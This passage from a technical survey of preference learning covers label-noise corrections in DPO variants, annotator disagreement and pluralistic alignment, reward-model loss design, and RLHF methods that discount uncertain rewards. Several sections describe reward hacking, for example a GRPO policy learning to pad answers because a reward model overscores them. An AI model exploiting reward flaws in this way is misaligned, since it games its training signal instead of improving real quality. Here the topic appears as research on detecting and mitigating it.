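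PLC-DPO and RW-DPO were stable under label flips only in the second epoch. After one epoch, PLC-DPO's win rate fell from 48.5% with no flips to 32.6% with 30% of labels flipped, and RW-DPO's fell from 48.8% to 31.6%. Both methods depend on the policy's margins, which are weak evidence of whether a label is correct until the policy has learned from other labels.

### Gains that finding flips can't explain

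A perfect detector would reverse exactly the flipped labels and so restore the original dataset. DPO on the original dataset scores 50 by definition. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO scored about 54 with flipped labels and 53 to 54 without them, so at least some of their advantage comes from something other than correcting flipped labels.

PLC-DPO put about 11% of its loss weight on reversed labels. At flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, flipped pairs received 10%, 20% and 30% of this correction, no better than chance. RW-DPO applied a smaller correction of 3% to 5%, of which 26% to 51% fell on flipped pairs. The two methods had the same win rates despite this difference. Luo and colleagues reconstructed PLC-DPO's corrections from the final policy, which may have memorized some of the flips by then, so the corrections may have been more accurate earlier in training.

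Cho and colleagues report two conflicting measurements at a flip rate of 20%. In one, a flipped pair had a larger flipped share than an unflipped pair 73% of the time. In the other, which concerned flips among hard pairs, the figure was 49%. It was only 29% at a flip rate of 5%, so PLC-DPO treated the flipped labels as more reliable than the others. Cho and colleagues don't reconcile the two sets of figures.

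RW-DPO and PLC-DPO also ranked responses less accurately than DPO. On clean held-out pairs, averaged over the three flip rates, DPO ranked 65.2% correctly, RW-DPO 63.0% and PLC-DPO 62.4%. cDPO had the highest accuracy, at 66.2%, but the lowest win rate. If the newer methods won because they had recovered the true preferences, their accuracy should have risen.

A dataset with no added flips still contains mislabeled pairs, and Wu and colleagues attribute Dr. DPO's gain on unmodified HH data to them. Cho and colleagues found that 22.9% of UltraFeedback's labels conflicted with a reward model's scores, and that PLC-DPO tended to give those pairs a larger flipped share. They call this reward model independent, but they cite the same source for it as for their judge. PLC-DPO may therefore partly be discounting labels that conflict with the judge's verdicts.

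However, the explanation that the data already contained wrong labels fits poorly with PLC-DPO's apparently random corrections. Suppose the reward model is right that 22.9% of the original labels are wrong. If some labels are then flipped at random, about 77% of the flipped pairs will have wrong labels, compared with 23% of the rest. A method that corrected wrong labels twice as strongly as right ones would then apply about 1.4 times as much correction to flipped pairs as to others. Luo and colleagues measured a ratio between 0.99 and 1.02 for PLC-DPO. The explanation also fits poorly with the results on HH-Golden, where PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO was largest. Wrong labels should be rare in that dataset because its creators replaced HH's chosen responses with better ones.

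PLC-DPO and RW-DPO both reduce the influence of pairs on which the policy's margin is low. These pairs may be correctly labelled but difficult, unusual or in conflict with the rest of the data. Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO improved greatly by dropping such pairs, while reversing the labels that a reward model contradicted hardly helped. The same effect could explain why PLC-DPO and RW-DPO perform alike, although only one of them reverses labels. The PLC-DPO ablation is evidence that this isn't the only cause, since a version that only reduced the weight of doubtful pairs averaged 53.4%, compared with 59.0% for the full method.

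**Faster training.** With no labels flipped, one epoch of DPO scored 37.8% against two epochs of DPO, while one epoch of PLC-DPO or RW-DPO scored almost 49%. DPO clearly had more to learn after the first epoch, so a method that learns faster would beat it with the same amount of training, even if every label were correct. Removing pairs that pull the policy in opposite directions could speed up learning. These experiments used the AdamW optimizer, which largely adjusts for the size of the gradient, so a more consistent gradient moves the policy further. The policy's distance from the reference model would give some indication of whether this happened. At a flip rate of 40%, Wu and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 7.96 for Dr. DPO and 8.32 for DPO, so Dr. DPO didn't win by moving further.

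PLC-DPO's advantage shrank when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the reward model as judge of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers. Its win rate on Vicuna's 80 prompts fell from 76.9% to 61.3%. On AlpacaEval 2, it was 61.4% with the reward model and 56.8% with Claude, which judged only 200 of the 805 prompts. PLC-DPO still beat DPO, but part of its lead apparently reflects what one reward model scores highly. Answer length is an obvious possible explanation, since Selective DPO tended to produce longer responses, but neither paper compares the lengths of its policies' answers.

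These explanations can all be true at once, and they don't rule out some benefit from catching flipped labels. On Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, PLC-DPO gained almost nothing until the labels became noisy. A direct test would be to shuffle the corrections among the pairs, which would keep their sizes but break any connection to particular labels. Any gain that remained after shuffling couldn't have come from identifying which labels were wrong.

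## When annotators disagree

A label may contradict the policy because the annotator wants a different kind of answer, not because they made a mistake. We can't tell which from a single label, so the evidence comes from the few datasets that keep several people's labels for each pair.

### Measuring agreement

Two annotators who guess will agree on about half the pairs, so researchers usually correct for chance. Cohen's kappa is

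κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If p_e is 0.5, agreement on 65% of pairs gives a kappa of 0.30. A weighted version penalizes opposite strong preferences more than small differences in strength. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of annotators.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024; not the LossDiff team), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual labels behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Agreement (weighted kappa) was only 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred different responses on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2,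 some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

Expertise doesn't remove the disagreement. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs. In 2,885 pairs, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, but the two groups still reached different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

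With so few votes, agreement is a noisy score for a single pair. If 70% of potential annotators prefer response A, four chosen at random will be unanimous 25% of the time and split evenly 26% of the time.

Individual annotators are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that each annotator gave on similar prompts. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people from many countries, the median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points in more than half of these comparisons. In another dataset, PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. Similar prompts can deserve different scores, but some of the disagreement between annotators probably comes from this inconsistency.

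### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement. The table lists the main causes, and a pair can have more than one.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
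| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse at all | 5% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described a server and the other acted like one, and either reading is reasonable. Another prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. Wrong labels are most plausible in the last row of the table, where some annotators may have missed a factual error. The table's percentages come from small samples, and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa of about 0.6), but error clearly explains only a minority of the disputes.

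### A weight applied to a 70/30 split

Suppose that 70% of people really do prefer A to B, and the dataset contains many of their labels. Let w_A be the weight of a label that favours A and w_B the weight of one that favours B. If a share p of the labels favours A, the weighted DPO or reward-model loss is lowest at

σ(m) = p w_A / [p w_A + (1 − p) w_B],

which is the same as m = log[p / (1 − p)] + log(w_A / w_B).

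| Treatment | Fitted preference for A | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Count every label fully | 70% | 0.85 |
| Halve the weight of every label | 70% | 0.85 |
| Halve the weight of labels for B | 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.15) = 82% | 1.54 |
| Drop the labels for B | 100% | No limit |

If the Bradley-Terry model can fit the true preferences, positive weights that depend only on the prompt and the two responses leave the target unchanged. Each pair's loss is lowest at its true preference, and one set of rewards reaches all those minima. Multiplying a pair's loss by a positive constant doesn't move its minimum. If the weight also depends on the label, with w_A used when the label favors response A and w_B when it favors B, the target reward difference between A and B shifts by log(w_A / w_B).

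Filtering by agreement can break the rule, because the developer computes agreement from the labels. Suppose four people label the 70/30 pair and the developer keeps it only if they are unanimous. All four choose A with probability 0.240 and B with probability 0.008, so the labels that are kept favour A 97% of the time instead of 70%. Predicting agreement from the text, or measuring it with a separate group of annotators, avoids this shift.

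### When the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that a population's combined preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry model even if each person's preferences follow it. DPO then ranks responses by their Borda count, the probability that a random annotator prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) likewise treats DPO as a voting rule, but one whose result also depends on the reference model.

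In one example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups give three responses these rewards:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, DPO ranks response 2 first, which also has the highest average reward. At 4%, DPO ranks response 1 first. Doubling the weight of every comparison with response 3 would have the same effect. So when groups differ, even weights that ignore the labels can change which response ranks first, because they affect which comparisons the compromise between groups fits best. Shirali and colleagues estimated group rewards from 1,519 survey questions and found that changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions.

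### Discounting labels that the model contradicts

Methods that trust a label less when the policy contradicts it fall on the label-dependent side of the rule. The simplest case is a weight of σ(m), as in Dr. DPO. On the 70/30 pair, the average push is

0.70 σ(m)σ(−m) − 0.30 σ(−m)σ(m) = 0.40 σ(m)σ(−m).

This is positive at every margin, so the policy moves towards 100% for A. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO use more cautious formulas but also give less weight to labels that the policy contradicts. A weight of 1 − σ(m) gives those labels more weight, which creates the opposite bias, and the policy settles at 60%.

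Whether the shift is a distortion depends on where the minority labels came from. If 83% of people prefer A and 20% of labels flip at random, the data will also show a 70/30 split. Halving the weight of the labels for B then gives 82% for A, close to the true 83%. If everyone prefers A and 30% of labels are mistakes, dropping the labels for B recovers the true preference. The split alone can't distinguish these cases from a real 30% minority.

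Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, measured what discounting can cost a minority. They trained reward models on PRISM preferences from seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel. A general reward model scored each pair first, and a label that it contradicted received the weight

exp[(r_w − r_l) / T],

where r_w and r_l are the general model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses and T sets how sharply the weight falls. Other labels kept a weight of 1. The paper treats a preference as specific to a country when the general model disagrees with it.

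| Training labels | Accuracy, all preferences | Accuracy, country-specific |
|---|---|---|
| All, equally weighted | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Contradicted labels discounted | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Only contradicted labels | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Tuned filter and discount together | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Discounting lowered overall accuracy by one point but lowered accuracy on country-specific preferences by a third, a loss that an overall test would hardly have shown. Oh and colleagues warn that higher country-specific accuracy isn't always better, since some contradicted labels are errors and a model trained only on contradicted labels becomes lopsided.

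Discounting labels can disadvantage experts as well as cultural minorities. Jha compared three open models, used as judges, with MultiPref's two groups of annotators, crowdworkers and experts. All three models agreed more with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points, so developers who used these judges to discount labels would tend to remove more of the experts' preferences.

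### Soft labels

One way to handle disagreement is to train on the vote share instead of a single winner. If a share p̂ of annotators chose A, the loss is cDPO's with that pair's flip rate set to 1 − p̂. The push towards A is then p̂ − σ(m), which reaches zero when the fitted preference σ(m) matches the vote share. Training on each annotator's label as a separate example has the same effect.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) found that the soft-label loss predicted preferences best but produced worse text. The paper's alternative, GDPO, multiplies the margin by 2p̂ − 1, which is 0.4 for a 70/30 split and zero for an even one. On a planning dataset, the small model PaLM 2-XS beat GPT-4's answers 66% of the time after DPO, 36% after training with the soft-label loss and 72% after GDPO. However, if p̂ is above one half, GDPO keeps pushing towards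 A at any finite margin, so it slows the move towards the majority but doesn't stop it at 70%.

The comparison also favoured methods that follow the majority. The soft labels were a larger model's probabilities, not human votes, and the same model judged the results. Win rate also doesn't reward a method for matching the split in users' preferences. If 70% of users prefer A, always answering A gives 70% of them the answer they prefer, while answering A 70% of the time and B otherwise does so for only 58%.

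A soft label preserves the estimate of how people are divided, but a policy that fits a 70/30 label perfectly can still give the majority's answer almost every time. At β = 0.1, a margin of 0.85 multiplies the odds of A over B by (7/3)^10, or about 4,800, relative to the reference model.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, found a more practical benefit from keeping everyone's labels. They collected ratings of model responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained models with DPO. Training on all the ratings reduced toxicity roughly 53% more than training on the majority vote. It also gave the models about three times as many ratings to learn from, which may explain part of the gain.

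### Treating disputed pairs as ties

A tie loss pulls the margin between two responses to zero. That suits an even split, but when 70% of annotators prefer one response, it trains the model toward 50%. It also fails to distinguish pairs where annotators are indifferent from pairs where they are strongly and evenly split.

Forced choices also hide whether people accept both responses. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether responses were acceptable, with three people judging three responses to each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses had majority support. The paper gives the example of Malaysia's year of independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and independent random judgements at that rate would put the 79%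 figure at about 80%. The result therefore shows that several answers are often acceptable, but not that different groups accept different ones.

With only one label per pair, a method has to predict which pairs people would dispute, and reward gaps are a poor guide. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap from a standard reward model could identify strongly disputed pairs. Their Bradley-Terry models scored 0.44 to 0.49, where 0.50 is chance. Models trained on every annotator's label to predict a distribution of rewards reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, but were still far from reliable.

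Cho and colleagues ran a similar check on PLC-DPO, which splits each pair into clean, flipped and tied shares based on the policy's margin. They used a model trained on UltraFeedback to score all 10,461 MultiPref pairs without further training.

| Human labels | Pairs | Mean tied share |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,413 | 0.081 |
| Divided | 4,774 | 0.090 |
| Mostly ties | 1,274 | 0.100 |

The order is right and the differences are too consistent to be chance, but they are tiny. Even where most people called a tie, about 90% of the weight went to the clean and flipped states. The formula may be partly responsible, since the starting shares limit how large the tied share can become. The tied share could never exceed about 11% with the starting shares of 80%, 10% and 10% used earlier to illustrate the method. Cho and colleagues don't report the starting shares they used.

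Cho and colleagues report only the tied share for MultiPref, so it isn't clear whether PLC-DPO also tends to reverse disputed labels. A related test suggests that it might. When they added pairs with exactly equal ratings to UltraFeedback, the method responded mainly by treating more of them as flipped. The mean flipped share was 0.194 for those pairs and 0.127 for the others, while the mean tied share was 0.094 for those pairs and 0.084 for the others.

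### Modelling groups or individuals

The most direct way to keep a minority's preferences is to learn them separately. Demographic groups are an obvious place to start, but people within them often disagree. Ali and colleagues found that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, yet Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 within the groups they studied.

If the aim is still one policy for everyone, a natural target is the average reward across groups. Shirali and colleagues prove that no number of anonymous labels is enough to determine it. Two labels from the same person allow an approximate correction. If every group labels every pair, an exact method keeps only the unanimous pairs and multiplies the margin in the loss by the number of groups.

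For example, suppose three groups have reward gaps between A and B of 2, 1 and −1.5, which average 0.5. All three choose A with probability 0.117 and B with probability 0.026, so the odds that a unanimous choice is A are about 4.5 to 1. The log-odds are 1.5, the sum of the gaps, and dividing by three gives their average. Ordinary filtering for unanimity omits this division, which makes the preference three times too strong.

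The exact method uses only 14% of the labelled pairs in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, every DPO-style loss that reaches the right policy must discard the disputed pairs. As a practical alternative, they propose training a reward model for each group, averaging the scores, relabelling the data and then running DPO. This uses all the labels but requires knowing which group each annotator belongs to.

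*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) avoids group labels by training a small ensemble of reward models whose split matches the annotators' split on each pair. If 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B, models with 70% of the total weight should too. Each model can then train its own policy, so at least one policy reflects the minority's view. The ensemble can't recover the real groups, though, because anonymous vote shares don't show whether the same 30% of annotators dissented on two pairs that both split 70/30.

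## Weighting the data of a reward model in RLHF

In RLHF, only the reward model trains on the preference pairs. The policy generates new responses and learns from the reward model's scores for them, so a bad pair can harm the policy only by distorting those scores.

This changes which pairs count as bad. In DPO, a pair of poor responses can make the policy more likely to write a poor response. In RLHF, the same pair may be useful, because the policy will write poor answers of its own and the reward model has to rank them. Wrong labels also have different effects. If many similar pairs are labeled correctly, the reward model may still learn the right ranking, and the policy is unharmed. Otherwise, the mistake affects the score of every new response with the same features. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so it tends to find such mistakes. The result is reward hacking, where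 the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

### Weights, soft labels and required margins

Let Δ be the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The plain loss is −log σ(Δ). If annotators or a judge also rated how much better the chosen response is, the rating can enter the loss as a weight w, a soft label p or a required margin t:

- Weight: −w log σ(Δ)
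- Soft label: −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)
- Required margin: −log σ(Δ − t)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists w = 2, p = 0.85 and t = 2 as typical settings for a response rated "better", the middle of the scale. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two scores apart with these settings.

| Loss | Δ = −1 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
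| Plain | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Weight of 2 | 1.46 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Soft label of 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| Required margin of 2 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

A larger weight on a preference pair makes the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses grow faster but sets no target for it. A soft label of 0.85 stops the gap at log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, which keeps the rewards small. A required margin makes the rewards larger, because the gradient is still substantial at a gap of 3.

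These losses also affect calibration, meaning whether σ(Δ) matches the share of people who prefer the first response. With the earlier 70/30 split between A and B, the plain loss gives a gap of 0.85, or 70%, and so does weighting every label equally. A required margin of 1 on every label raises the gap to 1.43, or 81%, while a soft label of 0.85 on every label lowers it to 0.58, or 64%. Strength ratings seldom give equal weights, though. If A's supporters call it "much better" (weight 3) and B's supporters call it "slightly better" (weight 1), the gap rises to 1.95, or 88%. A developer may want strong preferences to count for more, but σ(Δ) then no longer predicts the share of people who prefer A.

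The size of the rewards matters because the KL penalty has a fixed coefficient β. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Developers can correct a uniform change in scale by rescaling the rewards, but rescaling can't correct a change that widens some differences between rewards more than others.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a "Bradley-Terry loss with margin", modelled on the reward model INF-ORM. The name can mislead, because the margins of 1, 3 and 10 are weights that multiply the loss.

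### Comparing the losses

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) introduced the weighted loss, which they called Scaled Bradley-Terry, in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They likened weighting a pair to repeating it in the data, and noted that the weight doesn't require the pair's two scores to differ by a set amount. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs and tested it on RewardBench, where the weighted loss scored 92.7%, against 91.5% for both the plain loss and the required margin. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the scores were 93.7% with the weight, 93.0% with the margin and 92.7% with the plain loss. The weighted loss scored highest in both comparisons, but its advantage is small given a sampling error of about half a point on each score.

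The weights were applied to unusually clean data, with few ties or wrong labels. Three to five people had judged each pair, and Wang and colleagues had removed pairs whose ratings varied widely or whose average rating rounded to zero.

Afsharrad and colleagues compared the three losses on smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and added a fourth loss. It treats the ratings as intervals of the reward gap and learns the boundaries from the data. If "better" covers gaps between a and b, the loss for that rating is

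−log [σ(b − Δ) − σ(a − Δ)].

This loss is lowest halfway between the boundaries, so with a = 1.5 and b = 3 the gap settles at 2.25. The table averages their results over three models and two datasets. RM-Bench is another benchmark of labelled response pairs.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Required margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Weight | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |
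| Learned boundaries (symmetric) | 78.5% | 63.8% |

Individual results differ widely from the averages. On HelpSteer2, the margin scored 4.5 points higher than the weight with Llama but 5.1 points lower with Mistral. Choosing safely among the first three losses requires a test on the model and data at hand.

In a separate comparison with the plain loss, the learned boundaries reduced the average reward gap on wrongly ranked pairs from 3.8 to 0.5. Afsharrad and colleagues take this to mean that the remaining mistakes are mild, but their method penalizes large boundaries, which probably makes all its rewards smaller. The gaps on correctly ranked pairs would show how much of the reduction is only a change of scale.

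### Sorting pairs with ten reward models

Most datasets have no strength ratings, so Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, estimated strength with reward models. They trained ten on the HH data, each with the pairs in a different random order, and averaged the ten models' reward gaps to get each pair's preference strength. Unlike the preference difference of Lin and colleagues, this score keeps its sign, so a negative value means the models contradict the label on average. About a quarter of the pairs had negative values.

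In one pair with a strength near zero, both responses asked similar questions of a user who wanted a running routine. In a pair with a strength of 9.2, the chosen response refused to give a singer's home address and the rejected one gave it. On the validation set, GPT-4 agreed with 96% of the labels for the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54% for pairs near zero and 16% for the 500 pairs with the most negative strength.

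The team then trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did no better. The other six models worked well, although the one trained on the highest tenth wasn't the best. Its training loss quickly fell to almost zero while its validation loss rose, which suggests that it had learned superficial patterns.

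The treatments had different effects on these groups:

- Reversing the labels of the lowest 20% turned harmful data into useful data.
- Soft labels helped most on the highest 10%, where they slowed the overfitting.
- A required margin equal to the preference strength helped only slightly on the highest 10%, whose gaps were already wide, but clearly helped on the full dataset. Combining it with soft labels worked particularly well on the highest 10%.

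(The formula as printed puts the margin outside the log-sigmoid, where it would have no effect on training. The description matches the usual form, with the margin inside.)

Reversing labels is appropriate only for pairs with clearly negative preference strength. Near zero, where GPT-4 agreed with 54% of the labels, reversing them would make the data slightly worse. The ten models were also trained on the same data, only in different orders, so a bias common to most of the labels would appear in all ten.

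On the full dataset, the plain and margin-only reward models scored highest on the original validation labels, which contain the same kind of noise as the training labels. On GPT-4's labels, the accuracy of these two models fluctuated, and the models that reversed or softened suspect labels did better overall. During PPO without a KL penalty, policies trained with the plain and margin-only models eventually drifted quickly and erratically from the reference model, while the other policies drifted at a steady rate.

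GPT-4-turbo judged all four treated versions clearly better than the baseline on harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on helpful ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmlessness labels were noisier, so cleaning them helped more. Label cleaning can't be the whole explanation, because the margin-only version also improved without correcting any labels.

### DORM

*DORM* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) learns the weights instead of setting them by rule. Its reward model predicts ratings for single responses on 12 attributes, so the weights multiply a squared prediction error rather than −log σ(Δ).

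The initial weight depends on uncertainty and disagreement. A reward model scores each response several times with different neurons switched off at random. The variance of these scores is the uncertainty u. The disagreement q is the distance between the average score and the label, divided by the range of the scores. The weight is

w₀ = exp(u − γq),

where γ sets how much disagreement counts. The formula favours examples that the model is unsure about and discounts those where it confidently contradicts the label. To check it, Zhang and colleagues compared hard examples, where people rated the two responses almost equally, with examples whose ratings they had deliberately altered. The hard ones averaged u = 0.23 and q = 0.34, and the altered ones u = 0.14 and q = 0.62. With γ = 1, chosen here for illustration, the weights would be 0.90 and 0.62. The formula separates the groups, but only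 moderately.

Two-level optimization then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on validation data, with a penalty for moving far from w₀. This optimization raised training time from 2.4 to 3.5 hours per epoch.

DORM's implementation sets one weight for each dataset, not for each example, so it mainly adjusts the mix of five datasets. During training, the weight of HelpSteer2 rose from 0.26 to 0.32, and that of OffsetBias, a dataset meant to reduce judges' biases, fell from 0.16 to 0.06.

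With 50,000 training examples and 5,000 validation examples, the 12-billion-parameter DORM model scored 90.5% on RewardBench. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 585,000 examples, scored 90.4%. The saving in data is less remarkable next to URM, another 8-billion-parameter model, which reached 89.9% with 20,000 examples. An ablation with 3,500 validation examples gives a better idea of what the weights contributed:

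| Version | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.3% |
| Initial weights only | 86.4% |
| Two-level optimization only | 89.1% |
| Both | 90.2% |

Most of the gain came from the validation data, even though the first two versions were allowed to train on it. In a noise test with a 3-billion-parameter model, DORM already led equal weights by 2.7 points with no flipped labels, and by 3.6 points when 10,000 of the 50,000 labels were flipped. Dataset-level weights can't separate individual flipped labels from correct ones, and DORM's validation labels stayed clean while the baseline used the same examples as ordinary training data.

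Zhang and colleagues also used each reward model to label 40,000 pairs, trained a Mistral-7B policy on each set of labels with DPO, and had another reward model judge the policies. The policy trained on DORM's labels won 61.2% of comparisons against the one trained on labels from the equally weighted reward model, and 53.2% against the one trained on ArmoRM's labels. This experiment tests DORM as an annotator, but not whether its rewards remain reliable when a policy is trained to maximize them on new responses it generates.

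### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Benchmarks such as RewardBench measure how often a reward model ranks two given responses correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proved that however accurate these rankings are, the policy improves very slowly when its own typical responses receive similar scores. The paper calls the spread of these scores the reward variance.

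For example, suppose a policy writes a good answer half the time and a mediocre one the other half. The gradient with respect to the log-odds of the good answer is 0.5 × 0.5 × the difference in reward. A reward model that scores the two answers 0.51 and 0.50 ranks them correctly but gives a gradient of only 0.0025. A second reward model that scores them 0.8 and 0.2 gives a gradient of 0.15, 60 times as large, even if it misranks many answers that this policy rarely writes.

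Razin and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, using ArmoRM in place of true human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs written by the policy. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale so that differences in their overall size wouldn't decide the result.

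The perfectly accurate model improved the policy significantly more slowly than the less accurate ones. After one epoch, the policy's true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, and Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy isn't always negatively related to improvement. Accuracy matters more with longer training, because an inaccurate reward eventually leads to reward hacking. They also found that the best of four public reward models depended on the policy being trained.

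This may explain why policies improved when Lin and colleagues filtered the data by preference difference, even though the reward models became more confident rather than more accurate. A ranking benchmark would not have shown most of that benefit. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu and Singhal, 2025) reports a related trade-off between how well a model ranks responses and how well it writes them, in a version of DPO that learns the required margins from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger.

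### Trusting the reward less during reinforcement learning

Once reinforcement learning begins, a developer can still discount the score of a response when the reward model is unsure about it. An established way to measure this doubt is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. The policy can then maximize their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

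r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E averages over the reward models. A very large β gives the average and a β near zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose five reward models score a response 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0. The average and variance are both 3.2. At β = 1, the exact formula gives 1.54 and the variance rule gives 1.60. At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives 0.16 but the variance rule gives −12.8, far below every score. Hahami and colleagues show the same problem in a figure, yet recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles. Their paper is purely theoretical, but it summarizes earlier experiments by other researchers. Those experiments found that such penalties reduce reward hacking, but that reward models in an ensemble can share the same faults.

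More recent proposals work with a single reward model and adapt GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). In GRPO, the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates how one bad reward score can distort the advantages of a whole group of responses. In its example, the prompt asks for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, but a padded, repetitive one scores 20 and raises the group's average to 9. The good answer then gets an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one gets +1.66, which trains the policy to pad its answers.

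Their method, UARM, trains the reward model to predict a range of likely rewards, and converts the width of the range into a noise variance. It subtracts the group's average noise from the variance of the scores to get a signal variance. It then recalculates each advantage, dividing by the square root of the signal variance instead of the group's standard deviation, and multiplies the result by

signal variance / (signal variance + the response's own noise variance).

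Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the other three. The padded answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.40. But the good answer's advantage becomes −0.22, slightly lower than before, because the method still compares it with the distorted average and divides by a smaller number. If the padded answer's noise variance were 200, the average noise would exceed the variance of the scores, and the method would give the whole group almost no weight.

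UARM's effect on a policy is still unknown. The abstract reports less reward hacking, but the experiments test only the reward model, and Pan and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. On the half of the test responses with the narrowest ranges, UARM explained 54% of the variation in HelpSteer ratings and 79% in UltraFeedback ratings, compared with 53% and 77% for the best competing methods.

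SignCert-PO has been through that test. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how much the reward model's last layer would have to change before a response's advantage switched sign. For a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the answer is

radius = |advantage| / distance,

where the distance is between the response's internal features and the group's average features. The method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/radius. With ε = 0.2 and a distance of 2, an advantage of 1 shrinks to 0.6, while an advantage of 0.2 becomes −0.2. The method therefore reverses the most fragile updates instead of merely weakening them. It sets ε from the radii in each batch.

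Ono and colleagues trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 policies on TL;DR and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and used a stronger reward model to judge the results. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in most settings, ahead of unmodified training, an ensemble with a variance penalty and two other methods against reward hacking. It needs neither extra reward models nor the original preference data.

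*XRPO* (2025) also adapts GRPO to uncertainty, but the uncertainty is in the estimate of each prompt's average reward. It samples more responses for prompts where this estimate is still poor, which doesn't help if the reward model itself is wrong.

SignCert-PO can also miss a reward model's consistent mistakes. If the preference data systematically favoured long answers, a long answer may score so far above the group that no small change to the reward model's last layer would make its advantage negative. The method would then leave most of that advantage in place, and the error would have to be corrected in the preference pairs.

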